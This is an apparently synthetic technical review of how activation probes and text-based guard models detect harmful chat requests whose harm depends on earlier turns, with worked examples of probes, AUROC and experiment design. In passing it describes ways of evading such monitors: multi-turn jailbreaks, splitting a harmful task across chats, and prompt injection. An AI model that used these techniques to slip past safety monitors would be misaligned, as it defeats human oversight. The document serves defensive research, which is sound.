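# Detecting Harmful Requests Whose Harm Depends on Earlier Context: Activation Probes and Text Classifiers

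## Background: classifiers that read text and probes that read activations

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this training is not yet robust enough on its own. Providers therefore add a separate detector, which scores what the user sends and can stop the answer.

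There are two main kinds of detector. A text classifier reads the words of the request. An activation probe reads activations, the vectors of numbers that the assistant's own model computes for each piece of text while it processes the request.

The choice between classifiers and probes may matter most when the harm in a request depends on what came before it. "How much of it would I need?" is an ordinary question after a conversation about bread flour and a dangerous one after a conversation about poisoning a relative. The final message (the user's most recent one) is the same in both cases, but the context differs. Context here means everything the model has read before the final message: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), earlier turns by the user and the assistant, documents, and results from tools such as web search.

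### What a chat model receives

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, describes the conversion. The library stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (usually system, user or assistant) and content. A template then joins the messages in order and inserts control tokens, which mark where a message begins or ends and who wrote it.

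Templates differ even between chat models built from the same base model. The guide compares two built from Mistral-7B. One marks the start and end of each user message, while the other labels every speaker's role. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model replies instead of continuing the user's message. Researchers often apply a probe at this last position, because by then the model has processed the whole conversation.

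The model that answers a request has the earlier context, but a separate detector receives only the parts its designers pass to it.

### Text classifiers and guard models

Text classifiers range from simple word statistics to full language models. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta released an early example, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe in detail. Its input has four parts:

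- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the policy, as a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows;
- the conversation, with one turn or several;
- the required output format.

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. Each verdict is a single token, so its probability can serve as a score. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can try different categories without retraining the model.

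A guard model that accepts a long conversation may not have learned to use it. Inan and colleagues built their dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses by taking only the first user prompt from each conversation in an older collection and generating new responses. Their format allowed for several turns, but the examples came from single exchanges. In the prompt format for a later version, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the model receives the conversation but is asked to assess the safety of only the last message from the chosen speaker. It can use earlier turns to make that assessment.

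Other guard models do not read the earlier turns. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that screens a user's request before it reaches the assistant, using only that request and the policy it learned in training. OpenAI has released a slower, more flexible model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before assigning a label. OpenAI reports that this approach works especially well in nuanced domains and when label quality matters more than speed.

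A provider can also prompt a general-purpose model without specialised training. Kramár and colleagues did this with several Gemini models, combining a fixed detection prompt with the user's text and reading the verdict from the reply.

When comparing text classifiers with probes, the classifier's input matters as much as how the classifier was built. A last-message classifier receives only the final message, while a full-context classifier receives the same conversation that the monitored model read. The same guard model can be used as either.

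### How a linear probe works

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe to study such layers in networks that recognise images. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without influencing the model.

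Let xₜ be the activation vector at token t in a chosen layer. The probe consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a single number b, the bias. It turns a conversation into a decision in four steps:

1. Score each token: sₜ = w·xₜ + b. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of w and xₜ and adds up the results.
2. Pool the token scores into one score S, for example by taking their mean.
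3. Convert S into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).
4. Flag the conversation if the result is above a threshold τ.

To train the probe, researchers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful conversations score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The model itself does not change. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a simpler method, setting w to the average activation of harmful requests minus that of harmless requests. Other probes follow the same principle but replace the dot product with a small neural network or combine activations from several layers.

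The way a probe pools its token scores can decide whether it flags a text. Suppose three tokens score −2, 4 and −1. Their mean is about 0.33, which the sigmoid turns into 0.58. The maximum gives 0.98, and the last token gives 0.27. With a threshold of 0.7, only the probe that takes the maximum would flag this text. Taking the mean can dilute a short harmful passage in a long conversation. Taking the maximum avoids that problem, but one stray token can then be enough to flag the text.

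In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules on conversations that might lead to significant harm. The plain mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. They attribute this to the label often depending on every token in the conversation. If they are right, the choice of pooling rule matters a good deal for detecting harm spread over several turns.

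### How earlier text reaches later activations

Chat models are built on the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Its central operation, attention, lets the vector at one token take in information from the vectors at other tokens, in proportion to weights that the model computes. To generate text, the model uses causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes how the model sets the raw attention score of every later position to minus infinity before it turns the scores into weights. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so later positions get a weight of zero, and the output at position i can depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to i.

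A probe on the tokens of the final message therefore reads vectors that the model computed from those tokens and everything before them. In the flour and poison example, the words "how much of it would I need" produce different activations in the two conversations, but a last-message classifier receives the same string both times and must return the same score.

The probe may still fail to separate the two cases. Causal attention makes the earlier text available to later activations, but the layer that the probe reads must also contain the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and using that information must reduce the probe's error on the training examples.

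Activations also depend only on earlier text, so those of an early message are the same whatever the user writes next. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty this creates for probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. Two conversations can share a harmless opening even if only one later becomes harmful. If training applies the whole conversation's label to every token equally, it pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that opening. The paper's solution was to give most of the training weight to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest.

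Some experiments with probes don't involve context. Schwarz ran each request through the model with no chat template and no earlier turns. A probe used this way has no more context than a last-message classifier.

Text classifiers also have a theoretical point in their favour. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can never add information about its source. For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the conversation, so they hold no information about harm that the full text lacks. In principle, then, a full-context classifier has all the information it needs. But processing can make information much easier to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a person who needs to spot a lion in time, for whom a photograph is useful but the raw computer code of the same image file is of little use. Only experiments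 can show whether a classifier extracts as much from the text as a probe does from the activations.

### Error rates and AUROC

Probes and text classifiers both produce scores, so the same measures apply to both. A detector flags every conversation that scores above a chosen threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful conversations it misses. For example, suppose a detector gives four harmful conversations the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.65, it flags one of the five harmless conversations and misses two of the four harmful ones, so its false positive rate is 20% and its false negative rate is 50%.

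| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect ranking, according to *Classification*, a page from Google's machine learning course. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

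A detector can have a high AUROC and still block too many legitimate requests to be usable. Schwarz tested five probes that reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. Schwarz then ran them with the same thresholds on 70 pairs of requests, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. One probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

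The threshold matters even more because most traffic is harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. If the probe had the same rates on a million conversations, of which 1,000 were high-stakes, it would catch 430 of those and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms.

### Why probes need a text baseline

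Probes appeal to providers because they reuse activations that the assistant's model must compute anyway to answer, and add only a small calculation of their own. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Google has used probes in Gemini, and many systems run them as the first stage of a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more.

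A probe's score means little by itself, since the test may be easy for any detector. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that told harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy. On the same task, naive Bayes, a statistical method that here only counted words and short word sequences, had an accuracy between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of the test prompts but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless versions. On unfamiliar data, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

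Tests that use whole conversations give probes further shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. They built a baseline from seven numbers that described only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC on the standard test was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. A probe can therefore respond to context in a trivial sense, by tracking how far the conversation has gone.

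In other cases the text baseline strengthens the argument for probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728 on safe and unsafe prompts, while probes on four model families reached 0.878 to 0.931. Without the text-only score, a reader could not tell how much of the probes' performance came from the wording alone. Even so, beating a weak text classifier is a modest result, and a well-trained guard model would be a harder test.

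When harm depends on earlier context, the baseline classifier also needs to see that context. If a probe that reads a whole conversation beats a classifier that reads only the last message, the reason may be the activations or the additional text. Separating these explanations requires varying both the type of input (activations or text) and how much of the conversation it covers. The evidence therefore has to establish whether probes use context that last-message classifiers lack and, if they do, whether a classifier that reads the full conversation performs as well as the probe.

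## When the same final message is harmful in one context and harmless in another

The harm of a final message is context-dependent if the conversation is harmful when the message follows one context and harmless when it follows another. For example, "How long should I leave it?" is harmless after a conversation about bread dough, but harmful after one in which the user described hiding a tracking device in a former partner's car.

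The final message has to be the same in both conversations, which rules out many tests that vary a user's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. The versions are worded differently, so a classifier could in principle separate them without any context. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, comes closer to meeting this requirement. One of its pictures shows a person at a cliff. In the unsafe dialogue, the user first asks which part of the cliff is best for pushing someone off, and in the safe one, the user asks about precautions. The later questions, such as which rocks might give way under weight, are much the same in both.

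Almost any short message meets the definition, because someone can invent a harmful conversation that ends in, for example, "Yes, please". The important question for a detector is how often harmful and harmless conversations end in the same message in practice.

### Where the missing information sits

Whether the final message is harmful can depend on earlier turns, the system prompt or an assigned role, a fictional or professional framing, or the other parts of a divided task. The examples below are invented.

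| Source | Final message | Harmless context | Harmful context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | "How long should I leave it?" | Questions about bread dough | A plan to track a former partner's car |
| System prompt or role | "What's the address on this order?" | An assistant for a courier firm's dispatchers | A shop's public chatbot, open to anyone |
| Framing | "Write the message he sends her." | A scene in a novel about a con man | The user's own plan to get money from someone met online |
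| Decomposition | "When does that shift end?" | Arranging to drive a friend home | A series of small questions about a stranger's workplace, car and route |

Earlier turns are part of the model's input unless the application has truncated the conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 four-turn conversations in which the current request can't be safely assessed without the preceding turns, and it sorts them into ten mechanisms. These include a later pronoun or omission that refers back to risky content, fragments spread over several turns, pressure that builds up within a relationship, and a change in consent or authority that overturns an earlier judgment. For instance, a request to post a photograph should be judged differently once the user has mentioned that the person in it said no.

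The system prompt is also in the model's input, though a separate classifier may not receive it. It may describe the service without identifying the user. For example, a prompt for a dispatch desk implies that the user is a dispatcher, which is wrong if someone else has obtained the login.

A model cannot verify a user's claim that a request is for fiction or professional work. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, is refused, and then explains that the question is for a marketing course. They could treat such explanations as true because they built their conversations around harmless purposes that human annotators had validated. In deployment, there is no such guarantee. If a student and an impostor type the same conversation, no detector can tell them apart, whether it reads text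 or activations.

Decomposition means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The model receives all the pieces if the user sends them in one conversation. But if the user spreads them over several chats or accounts, each run of the model receives only one piece, and so does any probe attached to it. Only the provider could then connect the pieces, by linking records across sessions.

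### Risk that accumulates over a session

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a related failure for whole sessions, which they call conversational risk accumulation. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁ to tₙ, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates a policy. A function g scores each turn by itself, and a function G scores each turn in the light of the turns before it. Risk has accumulated if:

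- the session is harmful: y(S) = 1;
- every turn looks low-risk in isolation: max g(tᵢ) < τ, where τ is the threshold for a single turn;
- the history reveals the risk: some function G exists for which max G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold for the session.

Suppose a user asks four questions about a stranger, and g scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A filter that checks one turn at a time against a threshold of 0.5 lets all four through. If G scores the session 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over the same turns, a filter with a session threshold of 0.7 flags it at the fourth turn.

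The condition has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the per-turn filter, so the same session can count as accumulation under a poor filter but not under a good one. Second, the requirement that some G detects the risk is too easy to meet, because a function that returns 1 for every turn of every session meets it. This requirement needs a limit on false alarms, such as G flagging no more than 1% of harmless sessions on the same topics.

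Even with that repair, risk accumulation and context-dependent harm are not the same thing, and a few awkward cases bring out the difference.

A long chat with one explicit request in the middle is not a case of accumulation, because a last-message classifier run after every turn would flag that request. The harm of the last message may still depend on context, as in the cliff dialogue, where the user states the aim at the start and then asks ordinary-sounding questions. If the assistant merely refused the explicit request and the chat went on, the classifier would pass the later questions unless the system kept a record of the earlier flag, which is a limited use of context. When the explicit request is the final message, its harm does not depend on context, however long the chat is.

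An ambiguous message with no earlier context is a different problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a technical question about setting off a material used in fireworks from a distance, which could come from a display technician or from someone who intends harm. Some contexts would settle which, so the message fits the definition. But if the conversation starts with that message, a detector that reads the full conversation has no more information than one that reads only the last message. A better detector would not help, so the remedy is to answer carefully or ask the user a question.

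Coded messages differ in where their meaning can be found. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "gonna send a wellness check", which sounds protective but, after "got his addy", suggests swatting, which means making a false emergency report to send police to someone's home. The harm in this example is context-dependent because the earlier turns reveal what the phrase means. If the code is established slang, anyone who knows the slang can recognize the harm from the last message alone, and a last-message classifier that misses it does so because it hasn't learned the slang. If two people agreed on the code somewhere else, its meaning is not in the input, and more turns of the same chat may not help.

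### The ceiling for a classifier that reads only the last message

A last-message classifier must treat every conversation that ends in m alike. Let P(harmful | m) be the share of those conversations that are harmful. If the classifier flags m, it is right with probability P(harmful | m), and if it lets m through it is right with probability 1 − P(harmful | m). The best it can do is choose the larger. Averaged over all the final messages in a dataset, this gives

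best accuracy = E[max(P(harmful | m), 1 − P(harmful | m))],

where E stands for the average. Flagging m at random some of the time does not help, because the result is a weighted average of the two options and cannot exceed the better one.

Suppose that 100 conversations end in "How long should I leave it?" and that 30 of them are harmful. A classifier that reads only the last message gives all 100 the same score, so it must flag all of them or none. Flagging them all gives 30% accuracy. The highest possible accuracy is 70%, which requires flagging none and so missing every harmful conversation. The AUROC within this set is 0.5, because every pair of one harmful and one harmless conversation is tied, and a tie counts as half.

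This failure is easy to overlook in a larger test. If the test also includes 900 conversations whose final messages are enough to tell whether they are harmful, the highest accuracy a last-message classifier can reach rises to 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%. It could reach 97% and still miss all the context-dependent harm in the test. In real traffic, where perhaps one in 10,000 conversations ending in the shared message is harmful, never flagging that message would be right 99.99% of the time. The AUROC on those conversations would still be 0.5, so it is more informative than accuracy.

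On matched pairs, a classifier that sees only the final message can be at most 50% accurate, since each message appears once with each label. Yu, Jiang and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of dialogues in Chinese and English with identical final utterances. In each pair, the earlier turns show the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one dialogue, and endorsing it or recruiting for it in the other. The researchers counted a pair as correct only if a model classified both dialogues correctly, so a model that sees only the final utterance scores zero because it gives both the same label. With the full dialogue, their models got at most two of the 60 pairs right and flagged between 55% and 72% of the harmless dialogues. The test is small, and the researchers assigned the labels themselves without independent review. Still, the results suggest that a classifier may not use context even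 when it receives it.

A detector that reads the whole conversation also has a ceiling, given by the same formula with (c, m) in place of m. This ceiling is at least as high as the last-message ceiling. It is the same for a probe and a full-context classifier because the probe's activations are a function of the same conversation. It is below 100% when the input doesn't contain the deciding fact, as with the student and the impostor.

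Outside constructed tests, two long conversations seldom end with exactly the same message. A three-sentence final message often contains clues about the earlier conversation, which a classifier that reads only the last message can use. The ceiling on that classifier's accuracy therefore matters most for short replies and follow-up questions.

### What the label "harmful" refers to

The ceiling is calculated for a given set of labels, but "harmful" can refer to the user's intent, the content of the answer or the likely outcome. A novelist and a fraudster have different intents even if they ask for the con man's message in the same words. The answers may be identical, and the outcome depends on whether anyone receives the message.

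Labels based on intent fit the idea of a harmful request most naturally, but they require guessing what the user intends. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI sorted prompts into benign, dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful purposes) and malicious. They acknowledge that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier sometimes labeled a prompt malicious when it was arguably dual-use. They also show that a rule based on apparent intent can be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model answered the fireworks question in full but refused a version that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

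For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted its training towards the content of the answer. The central test in its policy on illicit behaviour became "meaningful facilitation", or whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Intent still matters when the user clearly states a wish to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

Content labels are hard to use for any detector that runs before the model replies, because they depend on the reply. After the same conversation, one model may refuse and another may comply. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, addresses this by labelling the prompt and the response separately. The annotators' majority vote on the conversation becomes the prompt's label. If that vote is "unsafe", a panel of language models judges the response by itself, because it may be a refusal.

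Labels based on the likely outcome can depend on facts missing from the conversation. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, give the example of a user who asks, "How can I get in shape for a big event?" Ordinary diet advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The researchers used a language model as a judge to rate the safety of answers to health and finance questions on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile. The gap did not fully close when the prompts included details that users said they would disclose, or details that professionals considered relevant. The researchers did not validate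 the judge against human ratings on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Intent is probably the most workable basis for labeling context-dependent requests, if it means the intent a reasonable reader would infer from the whole conversation. Under that definition, the detector's input at least contains the evidence for the label.

### Why annotators disagree about the same message

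Annotators who see different amounts of a conversation are judging different things, so some disagreement is expected. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how context affects people's judgments of requests to language models. It describes each context formally using Contextual Integrity, a theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who shares what with whom, and in what setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context shifted their judgments significantly (p < 0.0001). The contexts were written to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so the result shows that context can change people's judgments but gives little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

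Research on online comments gives a better idea of how often context changes a label, though the estimates vary widely. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), annotators who saw the context labeled 13 of 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments (5.2%) differently from annotators who did not. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) found far more disagreement over 6,846 Reddit comments. One group of annotators saw each comment with the one it replied to, and a separate group saw it alone. Both groups labeled the comments as hate, counter-hate (speech that challenges hate) or neutral.

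| Label with the preceding comment | Hate when seen alone | Counter-hate when seen alone | Neutral when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

About a third of the comments that counted as hate in context looked neutral without it. One was "A brick is more effective," a reply to a comment about hitting a woman in the face with a chair. Weighted by how common each label was, the table's figures imply that roughly 38% of the labels differed between the groups.

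Much of the gap between 5% and 38% probably comes from how the studies were designed. The Reddit study searched for conversations with hate words and offered three labels, while the Wikipedia study sampled comments at random and used two. Annotators also disagree when they see the same text, and neither figure separates that disagreement from the effect of context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes a comparison in which the same annotators labelled tweets without context and, three months later, with it. Labels changed for 12% of the tweets, but in 31% of those cases context had no particular importance, because the annotators had made a mistake in one of the rounds or the tweet was unclear either way.

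Context can also change labels in either direction. Of the 13 Wikipedia comments whose labels changed, nine became toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which covers 10,000 posts, found that context lowered toxicity scores more often than it raised them. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues found that the direction depended on which group a post was about. A detector that only raised its harm score as conversations grew longer would not reproduce these patterns.

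Yu, Blanco and Hong showed annotators only one preceding comment because a full conversation can affect annotators' own stance. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) withholds the entire history from its automated judge so that the model's earlier replies don't influence its verdict on the current one. The judge gets a description of the user's situation instead. This is sensible for grading a single reply, but it would defeat the purpose of labelling harm that builds up over the history.

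Labellers can disagree even when they see the whole conversation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) had two people check 182 multi-turn conversations that an automated pipeline had labelled unsafe. Both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 64.3% of cases, and neither did in 26%. The choice of labeller can also matter more than the amount of context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) relabelled conversations with companion chatbots and found that switching the annotator model changed three to five times as many labels as extending the context from 4 turns to 16. Those labels described what the user and the chatbot were doing, not harm as such, but the same check would be worthwhile for any dataset of harmful conversations.

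Labels made from too little context also distort comparisons between detectors. If annotators saw only the final message, a classifier that reads only that message could in principle match their labels perfectly, while a detector that correctly used the earlier turns would be marked wrong whenever those turns changed whether the message was harmful.

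## What a fair comparison between probes and text classifiers requires

When a probe that reads a whole conversation beats a guard model that reads only the final message, the gain could come from the activations or from the earlier turns. If it comes from the earlier turns, a provider could get the same improvement by passing the whole conversation to the guard model.

### Separating the effect of context from the effect of activations

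Four detectors trained on the same conversations and labels can distinguish between the two explanations. Two are text classifiers and two are activation probes. One of each kind uses the final message, and the other uses the full context. The AUROC scores below are invented.

| Detector | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, final message only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Text classifier, full context | 0.84 | 0.66 |
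| Probe, final message only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Probe, full context | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A paper that reported only the first and last rows would show the same gap of 0.26 in both studies. The score of the full-context text classifier splits that gap into two parts:

- context effect = full-context text classifier − last-message text classifier;
- representation effect = full-context probe − full-context text classifier.

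In Study A, the context effect is 0.24 and the representation effect is 0.02, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra text. In Study B, the effects are 0.06 and 0.20, so the earlier turns helped the text classifier only a little but helped the probe a lot.

The probe that reads only the final message shows whether probes outperform text classifiers even without context. In Study B, the probe scores 0.04 higher than the text classifier when both read only the final message and 0.20 higher when both read the full conversation, so most of its advantage comes from the earlier turns. If the advantage were 0.20 in both cases, activations would still be useful, but for reasons unrelated to context.

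To get that score, researchers have to run the model again on the final message alone. Restricting the probe to the final message's tokens in the original run isn't enough, because attention has already mixed earlier text into those activations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compares a model's activations for the same harmful response after the full conversation that led up to it and after a single prompt that stated the attacker's aim. The activations mostly overlapped with those from harmless exchanges after the full conversation, but moved towards those from harmful exchanges after the single prompt. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing context, because it also added an explicit request, but it does suggest that the context effect for a probe can be negative.

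*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that its detector, JDPI, performed better when it scored each user turn together with the earlier user messages than when it scored each turn alone. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%, and the share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. In both conditions, JDPI flagged a conversation if any user turn scored above the threshold. Another classifier in the same test flagged every conversation, with or without the earlier messages.

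JDPI's weaker version still received every turn, one at a time. That is a stronger baseline than a classifier that receives only the last message of a finished conversation, and it is closer to deployment, where a last-message classifier runs after each new message. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, which scores each user turn separately and keeps the highest score. If the labels describe whole conversations, the four-way design should use it too. Otherwise, detecting a single explicit request in the middle of a chat would count as a benefit of context, even though the request could be detected on its own.

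The full-context text classifier must also receive everything the model had read when the probe measured its activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this a condition of any claim that activations add something. A probe that reads activations at the end of the assistant's reply has access to the reply, so a text classifier that reads only the prompt is not a fair comparison. Truncation causes a similar problem. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu and colleagues cut dialogues of more than 512 tokens to their eight most recent turns. A classifier trained this way would miss a plan the user stated in the first of 20 turns, and a probe could outperform it for that reason alone.

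### Why activations cannot contain more than the full text

Gao also gives a short proof that activations hold no information about the label that the full text lacks. Let O be all the text the model has read, Y the label, and A the activations. The model's weights are frozen, so A = f(O) for a fixed function f. Two results follow.

1. Anyone who has O learns nothing more about Y from A. The conditional mutual information I(Y; A | O) measures how much A reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y once O is known. But A can take only one value for a given O, so observing it reduces nothing, and I(Y; A | O) = 0.
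2. The best unrestricted reader of O does at least as well as the best probe. Let h be any rule that turns activations into a verdict. The rule g(O) = h(f(O)) takes the text, computes the activations and applies h. It gives the same verdict as h on every conversation and so makes the same errors. Every probe therefore has an equally accurate counterpart among the readers of text, and some other reader of text may be better.

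A provider could build g by running a second copy of the assistant's model over the transcript and attaching the probe to it. This requires an extra pass through the model, which a probe on the original run avoids. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much performance remains when the same model rereads a paraphrased or reformatted transcript, or one with an added system prompt.

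Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made an earlier version of this argument in linguistics. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they showed that the language model BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, if no two inputs produce the same activations. They consider this assumption mild. A probe that averages over tokens discards some of what the activations contain, so it may have access to less information than the text contains.

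The proof fails if O leaves out something the model read. Providers may withhold a confidential system prompt from an outside guard model, or drop long documents to save money. The activations can then contain information that the classifier's input lacks, and Gao requires researchers to state the omission. The probe's resulting advantage may be valuable to a provider that cannot share the missing text, but it is still a context effect, since a text classifier given that text might do as well.

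### Information that is present but hard to extract

The limit applies to a classifier with unlimited computing power that already knows the best rule. Real classifiers have a fixed size and a finite set of training examples, and they can miss information that is plainly in the text.

Take four invented conversations. The user first says "I live at number 12" or "I live at number 14", and later asks how to get into number 12 or number 14 without a key. Assume that the request is harmful when the two numbers differ. The text settles the label every time. Now consider a classifier that adds up a weight for each occurrence of each word. All the other words are the same, so only the weights of the two numbers matter. Call them a for "12" and b for "14":

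| User's address | House to enter | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Harmless | 2a |
| 14 | 14 | Harmless | 2b |
| 12 | 14 | Harmful | a + b |
| 14 | 12 | Harmful | a + b |

The harmful conversations score a + b, which is the average of the harmless conversations' scores, 2a and 2b, so it can't be higher than both. Any threshold that lets both harmless conversations through therefore also lets the harmful ones through, and more training data doesn't change this. A language model may compare the two addresses while processing the conversation. If its activations represent the mismatch along a single direction, a linear probe can detect it easily. A larger text classifier could also make the comparison from the text.

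Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this distinction a precise form. They first fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true label a low probability) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the input. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with the input X. The usable information is the difference:

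I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the four conversations are equally common, their text contains one bit of information about the label, enough to determine it completely, but the usable information is zero for classifiers that add up word weights.

Processing can increase usable information without adding information in the ordinary sense. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message. Likewise, a positive representation effect means that the label was easier to extract from the activations than from the text, for classifiers of that size with that much training.

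Limited data can also distort the measurement. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In theory, activations that reflect the whole sentence can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than the word alone. But BERT's measured gain over fastText was negative in six of the 11 languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the predictors on a finite training set. A small gap between a probe and a text classifier, in either direction, could have the same cause.

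As Gao notes, a claim that probes are more efficient needs its own evidence, such as a learning curve or a test with matched resources. Researchers could train both detectors on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled conversations. The probe saves labelling if the text classifier matches it only at 10,000, and it saves computing if the classifier must be as large as the assistant's own model to match it. A provider might want a probe for either reason, even if the representation effect disappears with enough data and a large enough classifier.

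### Controls for shortcuts

The four-way design assumes that a high score reflects harm, but a detector that reads whole conversations could be responding to many other differences between them. Each of the following controls tests for one of these differences.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Identical final messages with swapped histories | The detector relies on the wording of the final message |
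| The probe rerun with the history removed | The probe would score as well without context |
| A baseline that receives only the turn count | Harmful and harmless conversations differ in length |
| A baseline that receives only the topic or the word counts | They differ in subject or vocabulary |
| Harmless chats matched for length | The harmless examples are unusually short |

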